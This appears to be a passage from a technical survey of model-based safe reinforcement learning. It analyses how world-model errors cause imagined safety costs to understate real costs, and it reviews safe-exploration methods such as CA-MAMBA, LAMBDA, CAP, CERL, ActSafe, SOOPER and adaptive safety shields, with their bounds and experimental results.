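Here $x_t$ is the latent state and $\hat{c}$ is the cost head's prediction. $\hat{V}_k(x)$ is the total cost that the model predicts over $k$ steps from state $x$, with $\hat{V}_0 = 0$. $P$ is the distribution of the next latent state when the robot acts in the real environment and the posterior encodes the robot's observation, and $\hat{P}$ is the model's prediction of that distribution. The outer averages are over the states and actions that occur in reality.

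$B_c$ is the error in the cost of the current step. $B_V$ measures how much the error in the next state changes the predicted future cost. A model that gets the colour of the floor wrong has a $B_V$ of zero if the colour doesn't affect cost.

For the shortcut, let $H = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The robot enters the shortcut at step 0, and any collision happens at step 1. At step 0 the real and predicted costs are both zero, so $B_c(0) = 0$. The model's probability that the gremlin is there is 0.2 too low, and its predicted cost if the gremlin is there is 0.8, so $B_V(0) = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. At step 1 the gremlin is really there half the time, and the cost head's prediction is 0.2 too low when it is, so $B_c(1) = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. The sum is 0.26, the difference between the real cost of 0.5 and the predicted cost of 0.24.

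The proof adapts the simulation lemma, a 2002 result by Kearns and Singh about how one-step errors add up. One way to write it is to imagine following the real environment for $t$ steps and then switching to the model for the rest:

$$M_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \gamma^s c_s + \gamma^t \hat{V}_{H-t}(x_t)\Big].$$

$M_0$ never uses the real environment beyond the starting state, so it equals $\hat{J}_H$. $M_H$ never uses the model, so it equals $J_H$. Going from $M_t$ to $M_{t+1}$ replaces one imagined step with a real one, which changes the total by

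$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[c_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{H-t-1}(x_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_{H-t}(x_t)\big].$$

By definition, $\hat{V}_{H-t}(x_t)$ is the predicted cost of the current step plus $\gamma$ times the predicted cost from the model's next state. Substituting this leaves $\gamma^t(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t))$. Adding up all $H$ changes gives the theorem, because the terms between $M_0$ and $M_H$ cancel.

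The theorem holds for any fixed policy and has no separate term for optimisation. Changing the policy changes both errors, because it changes which states occur in reality. Training on predicted cost favours policies for which the sum of the errors is large and positive, since these look safer than they are. The error measured on old recordings may therefore be much smaller than the error for the final policy.

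In practice, the cost returns used in training end with the critic's estimate, so the gap also includes the critic's error in the state where the rollout stops. If a collision lies beyond the end of a 14-step rollout and the critic misses it entirely, this error adds about 87% of the collision's cost, discounted to the end of the rollout, to the gap.

### Why a safety margin does not work

If the two errors were known to be small, a designer could leave a margin between the predicted cost and the limit. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the largest average cost error at any step and $\varepsilon_P$ the largest average total variation distance between $P$ and $\hat{P}$. Let $c_{\max}$ be the width of the range that real and predicted costs can take. Then

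$$|J_H - \hat{J}_H| \;\le\; \varepsilon_c \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t + c_{\max}\, \varepsilon_P \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t.$$

The transition error has the larger coefficient because a wrong state can affect the cost of every later step. Without discounting, the sums are $H$ and $H(H-1)/2$, so doubling the rollout from 14 steps to 28 would raise the first from 14 to 28 and the second from 91 to 378.

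CA-MAMBA, Shmueli and Shperberg's method, uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and 14 steps with predicted costs, which gives a margin of $13.1\,\varepsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P$. With a cost error of 0.004, a transition error of 0.01 and a maximum cost of 1, this is

$$13.1 \times 0.004 + 83.2 \times 1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.05 + 0.83 = 0.88.$$

A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode allows a cost of only about 0.33 over the same 14 discounted steps. The margin is larger than that, so even a policy with a predicted cost of zero would not qualify. The transition error would have to be below about 0.0033 for any policy to qualify.

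The bound is vacuous once the transition error passes about 0.16. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the cost over the rollout can differ by at most 13.1 between any two policies or models, and the bound at that error is already $83.2 \times 0.16 \approx 13.3$.

Real models seem to be far less accurate than required, though it is hard to be sure. Shmueli and Shperberg estimated the total variation distance between posterior and prior at 0.73 for each agent on a simulated two-legged robot. That figure overstates the transition error, because the posterior has already received the next observation. For example, if a gremlin turns left or right at random, even a perfect forecast would differ from the posterior by 0.5.

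The KL divergence in the training loss does not give a better estimate. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and the logged divergences of 3.2 to 6.5 nats per agent give bounds above 1. These bounds are uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1. A bound below 0.16 would require a divergence under about 0.05 nats, far below DreamerV3's floor of 1 nat.

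Bounds of this type are usually much larger than the gaps they bound. Timor and colleagues tested a related bound, with separate terms for errors in reward and in dynamics, on 525 small problems with known dynamics. It held every time, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was 29 on one benchmark and 286 on the other. But in the worst case on each benchmark, the gap came within about 0.1% of the bound, so dividing the margin by a typical factor would be unsafe.

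### How far off the model was

Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined and real cost over 14 steps in the last tenth of each of 18 training runs. Three runs were on a StarCraft battle with eight units per side, and fifteen were on a two-legged robot that incurs a cost when it runs too fast. The model under-predicted cost in 17 of the 18 runs. In the remaining run, the real cost was only 0.004, so there was little cost to under-predict.

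The imagined cost was about a third lower than the real cost in the two configurations that used CA-MAMBA's normal multiplier. In StarCraft, the imagined cost was 0.73 and the real cost 1.08. This gap of 0.35 is fairly clear, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over three runs. On the robot, the costs were 0.037 and 0.056, a shortfall of 35%, but the shortfall in individual runs ranged from 4% to 68%. With a multiplier that started at 1 instead of near zero, the robot's shortfall was 67%. These figures rely on the simplification that each episode's real cost is spread evenly over its steps.

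In StarCraft, the cost head's bias was under 1% of the real cost, so it did not cause the problem. The next-state predictions were too optimistic in all three runs, which lowered the expected future cost by about 0.063 per step. Putting these estimates into the decomposition gives a gap of 0.83, more than twice the measured gap, probably because the estimates rely on the cost critic, which also counts costs after the 14th step. The estimates are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. On the robot, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.002, but the measured gap is 0.020, so most of it is unexplained.

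A separate set of StarCraft runs, with a limit of 4, gives some indication of whether the policy was exploiting the model. The next-state predictions were too optimistic under every multiplier rule. The bias was about 3% of the critic's estimate when cost had no weight, and about 5% when cost and reward had equal weight. Optimising against predicted cost may have made the bias somewhat worse, but it cannot be the only cause. The comparison is imperfect, because a policy trained only to win also benefits from imagined battles in which its units survive.

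### Setting the multiplier from real cost

Under-prediction directly affects SafeDreamer's trained policy, BSRP-Lag, whose multiplier depends on imagined cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and the model under-predicts by a third. The multiplier stops rising when the imagined cost reaches 25, but the real cost is then 37.5. The designer could compensate with a lower limit, but would have to know the shortfall, which on the robot varied from 4% to 68% between runs with identical settings.

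CA-MAMBA avoids this by updating the multiplier from the cost $C_k$ of real episodes. With step size $\alpha$, the multiplier after each update satisfies $\beta_{k+1} \ge \beta_k + \alpha(C_k - d)$. Adding up $K$ updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (C_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\beta_K - \beta_0}{\alpha K}.$$

If the multiplier settles, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the long-run average cost meets the limit however wrong the model is. The guarantee is weak over a single training run. On the robot, $\alpha$ was effectively 0.00004 and the multiplier ended at about 0.44 after roughly 1,000 episodes, so the average cost per episode could have exceeded the limit by up to 11.

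The model still determines which actions the policy treats as costly. Because CA-MAMBA rescales its cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1, under-predicting every cost by a third makes no difference to the policy update, but uneven errors do matter. If two shortcuts have real costs of 0.5 and 0.4 but the model predicts 0.2 and 0.3, a higher multiplier pushes the policy towards the more dangerous one. The measured cost then goes up, and the multiplier rises again. Real cost measurements can show that the policy is unsafe, but raising the multiplier cannot correct it while the model ranks the shortcuts in the wrong order.

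In their StarCraft experiment with fixed weights on cost, Shmueli and Shperberg also tested multipliers learned from imagined cost and from measured cost, with a casualty limit of zero. The table shows the average and standard deviation over three runs of each setting after 100,000 steps.

| Weight on cost | Episode cost | Battles won | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from imagined cost | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 95% | 0.22 |
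| Learned from measured cost | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 95% | 0.54 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 97% | 1 |
| None | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 63% | 0 |

All three rules that give cost a weight clearly beat giving it none. The 0.44 difference between the imagined-cost and measured-cost rules is about one standard deviation, so with three runs each it could easily be chance. The 0.30 difference between the measured-cost rule and the fixed weight could also easily be chance. The fixed weight's 0.74 advantage over the imagined-cost rule is more suggestive, but it still comes from only six runs.

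The final weights differ by far more than chance would explain, since their standard deviations are only 0.01 and 0.02. Imagined cost therefore produced a weaker penalty, though under-prediction is probably not the only reason. Under-predicting cost by a third would by itself have reduced the weight only to about 0.36, not to 0.22. The two rules also use quantities on different scales: the imagined rule uses an average cost return over imagined states, and the measured rule uses the total cost of an episode.

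The robot results give stronger support for using measured cost. With a limit of 25, learning the multiplier from imagined cost gave an average final cost of 87, and only one of three runs met the limit. Learning it from measured cost gave averages of 16.6 and 10.2 in two sets of three runs, and the spreads imply that all six runs met the limit. With a limit of 5, both rules exceeded the limit on average (29.1 for imagined cost and 18.2 for measured cost), and the runs varied too much to show which rule was better. A fixed weight of 1 met the limit of 5 in all six runs, with about the same reward as the measured-cost rule.

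The model's cost estimates were therefore good enough to train a safer policy, but the measured multiplier was too slow to make full use of them. In the StarCraft battle, each unit of cost above the limit raises the weight by 0.00004, so raising it from 0 to 1 takes 25,000 units of excess cost. A faster rule added the latest episode's excess cost directly to the weight, but the weight passed 8 within 600 steps, and the teams avoided combat just as they did with a fixed weight of 5.

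### Keeping each update close to the data

Another approach is to keep the policy close to the behaviour that the model was trained on. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) develops a theory of when this works. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, where "safe" means that an update does not make the policy worse at earning reward. The method has no separate cost, so an agent could satisfy this condition and still collide more often after every update.

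In one example, an agent almost never takes an action that leads to a region where all rewards are negative. The recordings contain so few visits to this region that the model's errors there barely affect its training loss, and the model wrongly predicts a reward of 20. The best policy in the model therefore always takes the action, and the real agent earns less reward than before when it follows that policy.

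Their remedy limits how much an update can change the probability of any action. Let $D$ be the largest ratio between an action's new and old probability. If $D$ is below $1/\gamma$, and the model's predictions vary smoothly enough between nearby latent states, then

$$\text{real improvement} \;\ge\; \text{imagined improvement} - \zeta,$$

$$\zeta = L \left(\frac{\ell_R}{\gamma} + K \ell_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D - \gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

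$L$ is the average episode length, $\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ are the model's average reward and transition errors, and $K$ measures how sharply predicted value can change between nearby latent states. If the model predicts an improvement of 5 and $\zeta$ is 2, the real improvement is at least 3. The errors are averages over data from the current policy, so a designer can measure them before the update. This addresses the problem that a new policy visits new states.

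Like the cost bound, the theorem offers little assurance in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows an action's probability to rise by at most 1% per update. The proximal policy optimization step in CA-MAMBA aims to limit the rise to 20%, which the theorem would cover only for a discount below 0.83. With $D = 1.005$, the last factor in $\zeta$ is about 299, so over 1,000-step episodes a reward error of 0.001 contributes about 300 to $\zeta$.

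The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO). It includes the model's errors in the quantity that the update clips, so that learning a better latent state does not push the policy outside its permitted range. In a small maze where two similar-looking positions require different actions, ordinary PPO treated them as the same and earned a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to distinguish them and earned about 8. It also outperformed two comparison methods overall on 57 Atari games with added randomness.

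DeepSPI trains its policy on real experience and uses the model only to improve the latent state. Delgrange and colleagues also tried a version that trains the policy on imagined rollouts. It learned sensible behaviour in some games, but its median score was below those of the comparison methods. The theory explains why small updates protect against exploiting the model, but the good scores come from the agent trained on real experience, which cannot exploit its model in this way.

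### Correcting a safety check while the robot acts

While a robot is acting, every new observation shows how wrong the last prediction was. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this error to correct a safety filter, or shield. The filter uses a DreamerV3 world model and a learned safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if the safest available policy takes over. If the value of the next state is too low, the filter switches to that policy.

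At each step, the method does the following:

1. Encode the new observation, and measure the distance between the resulting latent state and the one the model had predicted.
2. Add this distance to a list of past errors, and choose a radius that should cover about 80% of errors.
3. Predict the next latent state under the proposed action.
4. Search within the radius around that prediction for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
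5. Use this lowest value, instead of the value of the prediction itself, to decide whether to intervene.

The radius adapts as the robot moves. An error outside it lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and an error inside it raises the rate by 0.01. These changes cancel out on average when one error in five falls outside. A maximum radius, set from earlier recordings, keeps the search from reaching meaningless latent states.

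If the floor on the shortcut were more slippery than in training, the filter would make a run of large prediction errors and brake the robot earlier. Cao and Bansal simulated a similar case, in which a car enters a zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. Three other learned filters failed to prevent a crash. One of them relied on disagreement between several networks, which stayed low because all the networks made the same mistake. The new filter's prediction errors rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the car steered away in time.

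In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an unmodified model, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. When Cao and Bansal altered the model's time step or delayed its observations, the adaptive filter had the most successes. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures but often left the task unfinished because the arm kept retreating.

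They then ran 480 trials on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each trial, the arm replayed a recorded sequence of actions, and the filter could intervene. Half of the recordings had ended in failure, so the trials could measure how many failures each filter prevented. Under ordinary conditions, every filter prevented a substantial number. When the model's observations were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. The search for the worst state roughly doubled the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 milliseconds available.

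The method's guarantee covers prediction errors rather than accidents. With the settings from the simulated arm, there is 95% confidence that no more than 47% of the errors in a 100-step run fall outside the radius. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier recordings, which may no longer be true once the filter starts intervening.

The filter reacts to errors it has already observed, so it gives little protection if the first large error occurs at the collision. It also corrects only for wrong latent states. If the classifier that the safety value is based on rates a toppled vase as safe, searching nearby states for a lower value will not reliably reveal the danger.

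## Can the agent stay safe while the model is still being learned?

An agent can stay within its cost limit from the first episode only if it starts with some knowledge of what is safe. A cost head usually learns to predict danger from recorded accidents, and the model's predictions are least accurate in the first episodes, when the agent has to choose what to explore.

Safe exploration means meeting the cost limit in every training episode, not only at the end. If $\pi_n$ is the policy used in episode $n$, its expected cost $J_C(\pi_n)$ must be at most the limit $d$ for every $n$. Most methods estimate where the model may be wrong and assume the worst there.

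### Measuring epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and shrinks as the agent collects more, unlike uncertainty from randomness in the environment. If a gremlin behind a pillar comes out on the left side half the time, a well-trained model gives that outcome a probability of 0.5, and more data will not change the prediction. The model might also predict a 0.5 chance of a hazard in a corner the robot has never visited, but a single visit could move that prediction close to 0 or 1.

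A single network gives the same output in both cases, but an ensemble can distinguish them. An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Five networks might predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 for the gremlin, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the corner. Both sets average 0.5, but their standard deviations are about 0.006 and 0.28. The standard deviation, usually written $\sigma$, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

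Five complete world models take a lot of memory and computing time. LAMBDA instead uses SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which gets a range of plausible models from a single training run. A network's weights fluctuate during training because each update uses a different batch of data. SWAG records snapshots of the weights, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and draws new sets of weights from it. LAMBDA takes a snapshot every 200 updates and gives older ones less influence, because the agent's data keep changing. It also varies the learning rate by up to a factor of five so that the snapshots differ more.

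Neither estimate is reliable far from the data, where all the networks can be wrong in the same way, as they were with Cao and Bansal's simulated car.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

LAMBDA draws five models from the SWAG distribution and runs the current policy in each of them from the same starting state. It then takes the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates. With $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of plausible models, this approximates

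$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, p') \le d.$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and the five models give these estimates:

| Sampled model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 |
| B | 15 | 22 |
| C | 9 | 31 |
| D | 14 | 20 |
| E | 10 | 19 |
| Average | 12 | 22 |
| LAMBDA's estimate | 15 | 31 |

The average predicted cost is 3 under the limit, so using it would lower the Lagrange multiplier. LAMBDA instead uses model C's predicted cost of 31, which is 6 over the limit, so the multiplier rises and the policy learns to avoid the behaviour that led to that cost. The reward of 15 comes from model B, and no single model predicts both figures. As et al. chose this combination because optimism about reward encourages the agent to try promising behaviour, while pessimism about cost guards against errors in the model.

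Five samples can easily miss the worst case. If 5% of the distribution's models predict a hazard, five samples include at least one of them only 23% of the time. LAMBDA draws new samples at every update, so the hazard still influences training, but not in most updates. If the cost estimates follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the pessimism is fairly mild.

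For comparison, As and colleagues trained a version of LAMBDA that averaged over its five models. LAMBDA generally found safer policies that also earned more reward, and the averaging version failed to learn PointButton1. The averaging version lacked both optimism and pessimism, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Pessimism did not keep LAMBDA within its cost limit during training. One likely reason is that pessimism works only if the real environment resembles at least one of the sampled models, which is doubtful after a few random episodes. Another is that LAMBDA's multiplier starts at one millionth, so cost has almost no influence on the policy at first.

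### A penalty that grows with uncertainty

Another way to be pessimistic is to add uncertainty to the predicted cost. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CAP, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\hat{c}_t + \kappa\, u_t\big)\Big] \le d,$$

where $u_t$ measures the model's uncertainty at step $t$. After each real episode, CAP changes the weight $\kappa$ in proportion to the difference between the real cost and the limit. Suppose a plan has a predicted cost of 20 and a total uncertainty of 4. With $\kappa = 1$, its penalised cost is 24, which is within a limit of 25. If the real cost turns out to be 30 and the step size is 0.1, $\kappa$ rises to 1.5. The same plan then has a penalised cost of 26, so CAP rejects it. The weight increases only after a real episode has gone over the limit,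 so CAP can need violations to find the right amount of caution.

For small problems with a countable number of states, Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty keeps every policy safe during training with high probability. The penalty in the proof is

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4K|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, $K$ is the number of training episodes and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For an 8×8 grid with four actions, $K = 30$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent would have to try every action in every state about 43,000 times to bring the penalty down to 0.05. The experiments on a grid of this size used 15,000 steps in total. CAP had no violations in 100 such experiments, but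 with the adjustable weight $\kappa$ in place of the theorem's penalty.

On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CAP exceeded the limit in about 2 of its 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian earned a similar reward but needed 1,000 episodes and exceeded the limit in 108 of them. CAP did less well on a camera-based racing task where any skid broke the limit. It used PlaNet's world model and skidded in 93 of 200 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, which never learned to drive, skidded in 101.

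### A barrier in front of the limit

A Lagrange multiplier starts to rise only after the policy has crossed the limit. CERL, which As, Krause and Sukhija introduced in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), makes cost count more and more as the policy approaches it. CERL trains an ensemble of recurrent state-space models, takes the highest cost that any of them predicts, $\bar{J}_C$, and maximises

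$$J_R(\pi) + \eta \ln\big(d - \bar{J}_C(\pi)\big).$$

The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, which would reward policies for approaching the limit and is presumably a mistake. The effective weight on cost is $\eta/(d - \bar{J}_C)$. If $\eta$ is 1 and the limit is 25, this weight is 0.1 at a cost of 15, 1 at a cost of 24, and 10 at a cost of 24.9. The optimiser also shortens its steps near the limit so that no single update crosses it. The method requires a starting policy already within the limit, since the logarithm is undefined beyond it.

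On three camera-based tasks with the Point robot and more obstacles than usual, CERL stayed within the cost limit of 25 throughout training, while LAMBDA and the model-free method CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. These results are medians of five runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit. CERL's final reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's on the Goal task. As and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser's assumptions are hard to satisfy in realistic settings, so CERL has no practical guarantee of safety.

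### Expanding a set of safe policies

An agent that only tries policies it can already show to be safe may never find a good one. Suppose the robot knows one safe route to the goal, and a much shorter route passes through an unexplored area. A pessimistic agent rejects the shorter route because it might be dangerous, so it never collects the data that would show whether that route is safe.

ActSafe deals with this by exploring for information before it pursues reward. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start with at least one policy that they assume to be safe. From the data so far, the agent builds a set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of all the dynamics that remain plausible, and the pessimistic cost of a policy is the highest cost it would have under any of them:

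$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_C(\pi, f).$$

A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d,$$

where $D$ bounds how much extra cost the differences between the two policies' actions could cause. If the limit is 25 and the known route has a pessimistic cost of 18, a variation with $D = 5$ is acceptable and one with $D = 10$ is not. Once more data have reduced the pessimistic cost of the known route to 14, the second variation is acceptable too.

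To speed this up, ActSafe chooses the policy in the safe set whose path has the greatest total uncertainty. In the example, the robot would drive along the edge of the unexplored area. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward within the safe set.

The paper's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the limit. After enough episodes, the agent's reward is also within $\epsilon$ of that of the best policy it could reach by expanding the safe set a given number of times. The number of episodes needed can be enormous, because the bound grows with the sixth power of the episode length, which is a factor of $10^{18}$ for 1,000 steps.

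The distance $D$ is just as conservative. For a 1,000-step episode with a maximum cost of 1 per step, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and changing an action shifts the next state by at most the same amount. Changing every action by 0.001 then gives a $D$ of about 10,000, so a policy could join the safe set only if it were almost identical to one already there. The practical version drops $D$ and accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the limit. This is still safe if the real dynamics are among the plausible ones.

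### From a Gaussian process to an RSSM

The proof uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth functions to data and gives an error bar for each prediction. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. Versions without pessimism incurred costs but eventually earned more reward.

Gaussian processes are hard to use with camera images, so the version for those tasks uses an ensemble of recurrent state-space models. Most of the theorem's assumptions then fail or become impossible to check:

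| Assumption | With an RSSM on camera tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent observes the full state, and the designer knows the cost function | Fails. The model infers a latent state from images, and a cost head learns the cost |
| With high probability, the real dynamics lie within the model's error bars | No guarantee. All members of the ensemble can be wrong in the same way |
| Dynamics and cost change smoothly | Fails for a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard |
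| Noise is Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere | Doubtful. An unseen gremlin may go either left or right |
| The designer can supply a safe policy at the start | Replaced by 200,000 steps of data collection without enforced safety |

Replacing the Gaussian process removes the reliable error bars, whereas the smoothness assumption would fail on these tasks with any model. In the camera version, As and colleagues also approximate the worst case by adding a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost. They tune this multiple by experiment.

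On three camera-based tasks with the Point robot, ActSafe had far fewer violations after the initial data collection than LAMBDA, CPO or SafeDreamer's trained policy, BSRP-Lag. Its reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's. All the methods had the same initial period of 200,000 steps, or 4% of the 5-million-step run. The harm done in that period may still be substantial. At unconstrained PPO's cost rate on PointGoal1, the robot would accumulate a cost of about 14,000 in those steps, roughly 40% of LAMBDA's total for its full training run on that task.

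The agent no longer stayed within the limit when As and colleagues replaced the log-barrier optimiser with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, even with the same initial data. Pessimism must therefore be combined with an optimiser that keeps the agent within the limit at every update. On three tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe earned much more reward than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the limit only once.

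A simulator can replace the initial period. In one test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one environment and then moved to another with different motors or floor friction. Without both pessimism and the log barrier, it did not always stay safe after the change.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing safe policy, called the prior policy, more directly. Its method, SOOPER, lets a new policy control the robot for as long as the prior policy could still take over safely. The prior policy may come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it can be slow but must be cautious.

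Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, \bar{Q}(s_t, a_t).$$

$\bar{Q}(s_t,a_t)$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action $a_t$ and then following the prior policy, plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way. The new policy acts if $\Phi_t < d$, and otherwise the prior policy does. Suppose the limit $d$ is 25, the cost so far is 10, and there is no discounting. If $\bar{Q}$ is 8, then $\Phi_t$ is 18 and the new policy acts. If the proposed action would take the robot between several hazards and raise $\bar{Q}$ to 16, then $\Phi_t$ is 26 and the prior policy acts instead.

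This works because, when SOOPER checks an action, its estimate includes the cost of following the prior policy from the next state onward. If the next check fails, the agent can therefore switch to the prior policy, a plan the previous check already approved. There is no earlier check at the first step, so the prior policy has to be safe from the start.

The new policy learns from imagined rollouts that end where the prior policy would take over. The final reward in such a rollout is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. For example, if a shortcut triggers the takeover and the prior policy would then earn 6, while a wider route avoids the takeover and earns 10, the new policy learns the wider route. Training needs no Lagrange multiplier because the rollouts already account for the limit. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration during the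 same training, so SOOPER, unlike ActSafe, has no separate exploration phase.

When Wendl and colleagues let the rollouts continue past this point, the agent failed to reach the best safe performance on tasks where the highest-reward policy was unsafe. The agent received no signal that its actions would trigger the prior policy, so it kept triggering that policy.

### What the SOOPER theorem requires

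The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every training episode. It requires the following:

- The noise in the environment is Gaussian, with constant variance.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and the designer knows how fast they can change.
- The dynamics belong to a class of functions that a Gaussian process can learn, with a known bound on their complexity.
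- The prior policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start. From any state, its future cost is also no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit.
- The real dynamics stay within the model's error bars throughout training.

The condition on the prior policy is demanding because the new policy may take the robot to places the prior policy would never have gone, and the prior policy must be able to get it out. A controller that is safe only because it stays on an empty part of the floor would not qualify.

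A second theorem for SOOPER shows that the total reward lost during training, relative to the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy's reward. SOOPER's proofs assume that the reward and cost are known, but Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned rewards and costs that adds the uncertainty in the predicted cost to the estimate.

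The uncertainty penalty in the theorem is too large for most practical purposes. Its weight is

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the error bars, and $\bar{C}$ is at least the maximum cost per step. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 4$, $\beta = 1$ and a noise level of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.01 at a single step would then add about 30 to the predicted cost, enough to exceed a limit of 25. The experiments use an ensemble of neural networks and treat the weight as a setting to tune, so they do not test the guarantee itself.

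### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued training in the correct ones. On five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a robot that has to avoid hazards, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. It earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also met the limit. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and SOOPER remained safe when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected every action, although this noise was not Gaussian.

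The prior policy also made learning faster. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than usual, agents trained from scratch failed to learn the task within the budget of 200 episodes. An agent that started from a trained policy and used hand-written braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

In one simulated task, the agent used camera images to swing up a pole without moving its cart too far to either side. SOOPER stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward. Its world model predicted the output of an image encoder already trained on a version of the task, so the agent did not have to learn to interpret images while staying safe.

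The hardware trial used a remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and collisions at higher speed incurred a higher cost. The prior policy came from a hand-built simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training and reached a final reward about twice that of the prior policy. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the trial with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, which they describe as about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy while meeting the limit.

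These trials included real motor and measurement delays, which makes them better evidence than another benchmark result. However, the tyres did not move, and a motion-capture system tracked the car, so the car did not have to detect obstacles with a camera. The second trial also depended indirectly on the simulator, because a policy trained in the simulator had collected the recordings.

### Learning the fallback inside the model

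SOOPER needs a safe policy at the start, but an agent may be able to learn one in imagination if a designer can define failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduced Dyna-SAuR, which trains a safety filter entirely on imagined rollouts. The filter learns to avoid failures and any state-action pair where the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A rollout earns a reward of 1 for each step that avoids both, and ends with a large penalty at the first step that doesn't.

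At each step, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. If the task policy proposes a forbidden action, the robot takes the nearest allowed action instead. The filter's output is a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, and an action $a$ is allowed if

$$w^{\top} a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = \big(2\|u\|_2 - 1\big)\,\|w\|_1.$$

The direction of $u$ determines which actions are allowed, and its length determines how many. For example, if a cart can receive a force between −1 and 1 and $u = 0.75$, then $w = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so the filter allows only forces of at least 0.5 and changes a proposed force of 0.2 to 0.5. Training includes a small penalty on the length of $u$ because the filter could otherwise stay safe by forbidding more actions than necessary.

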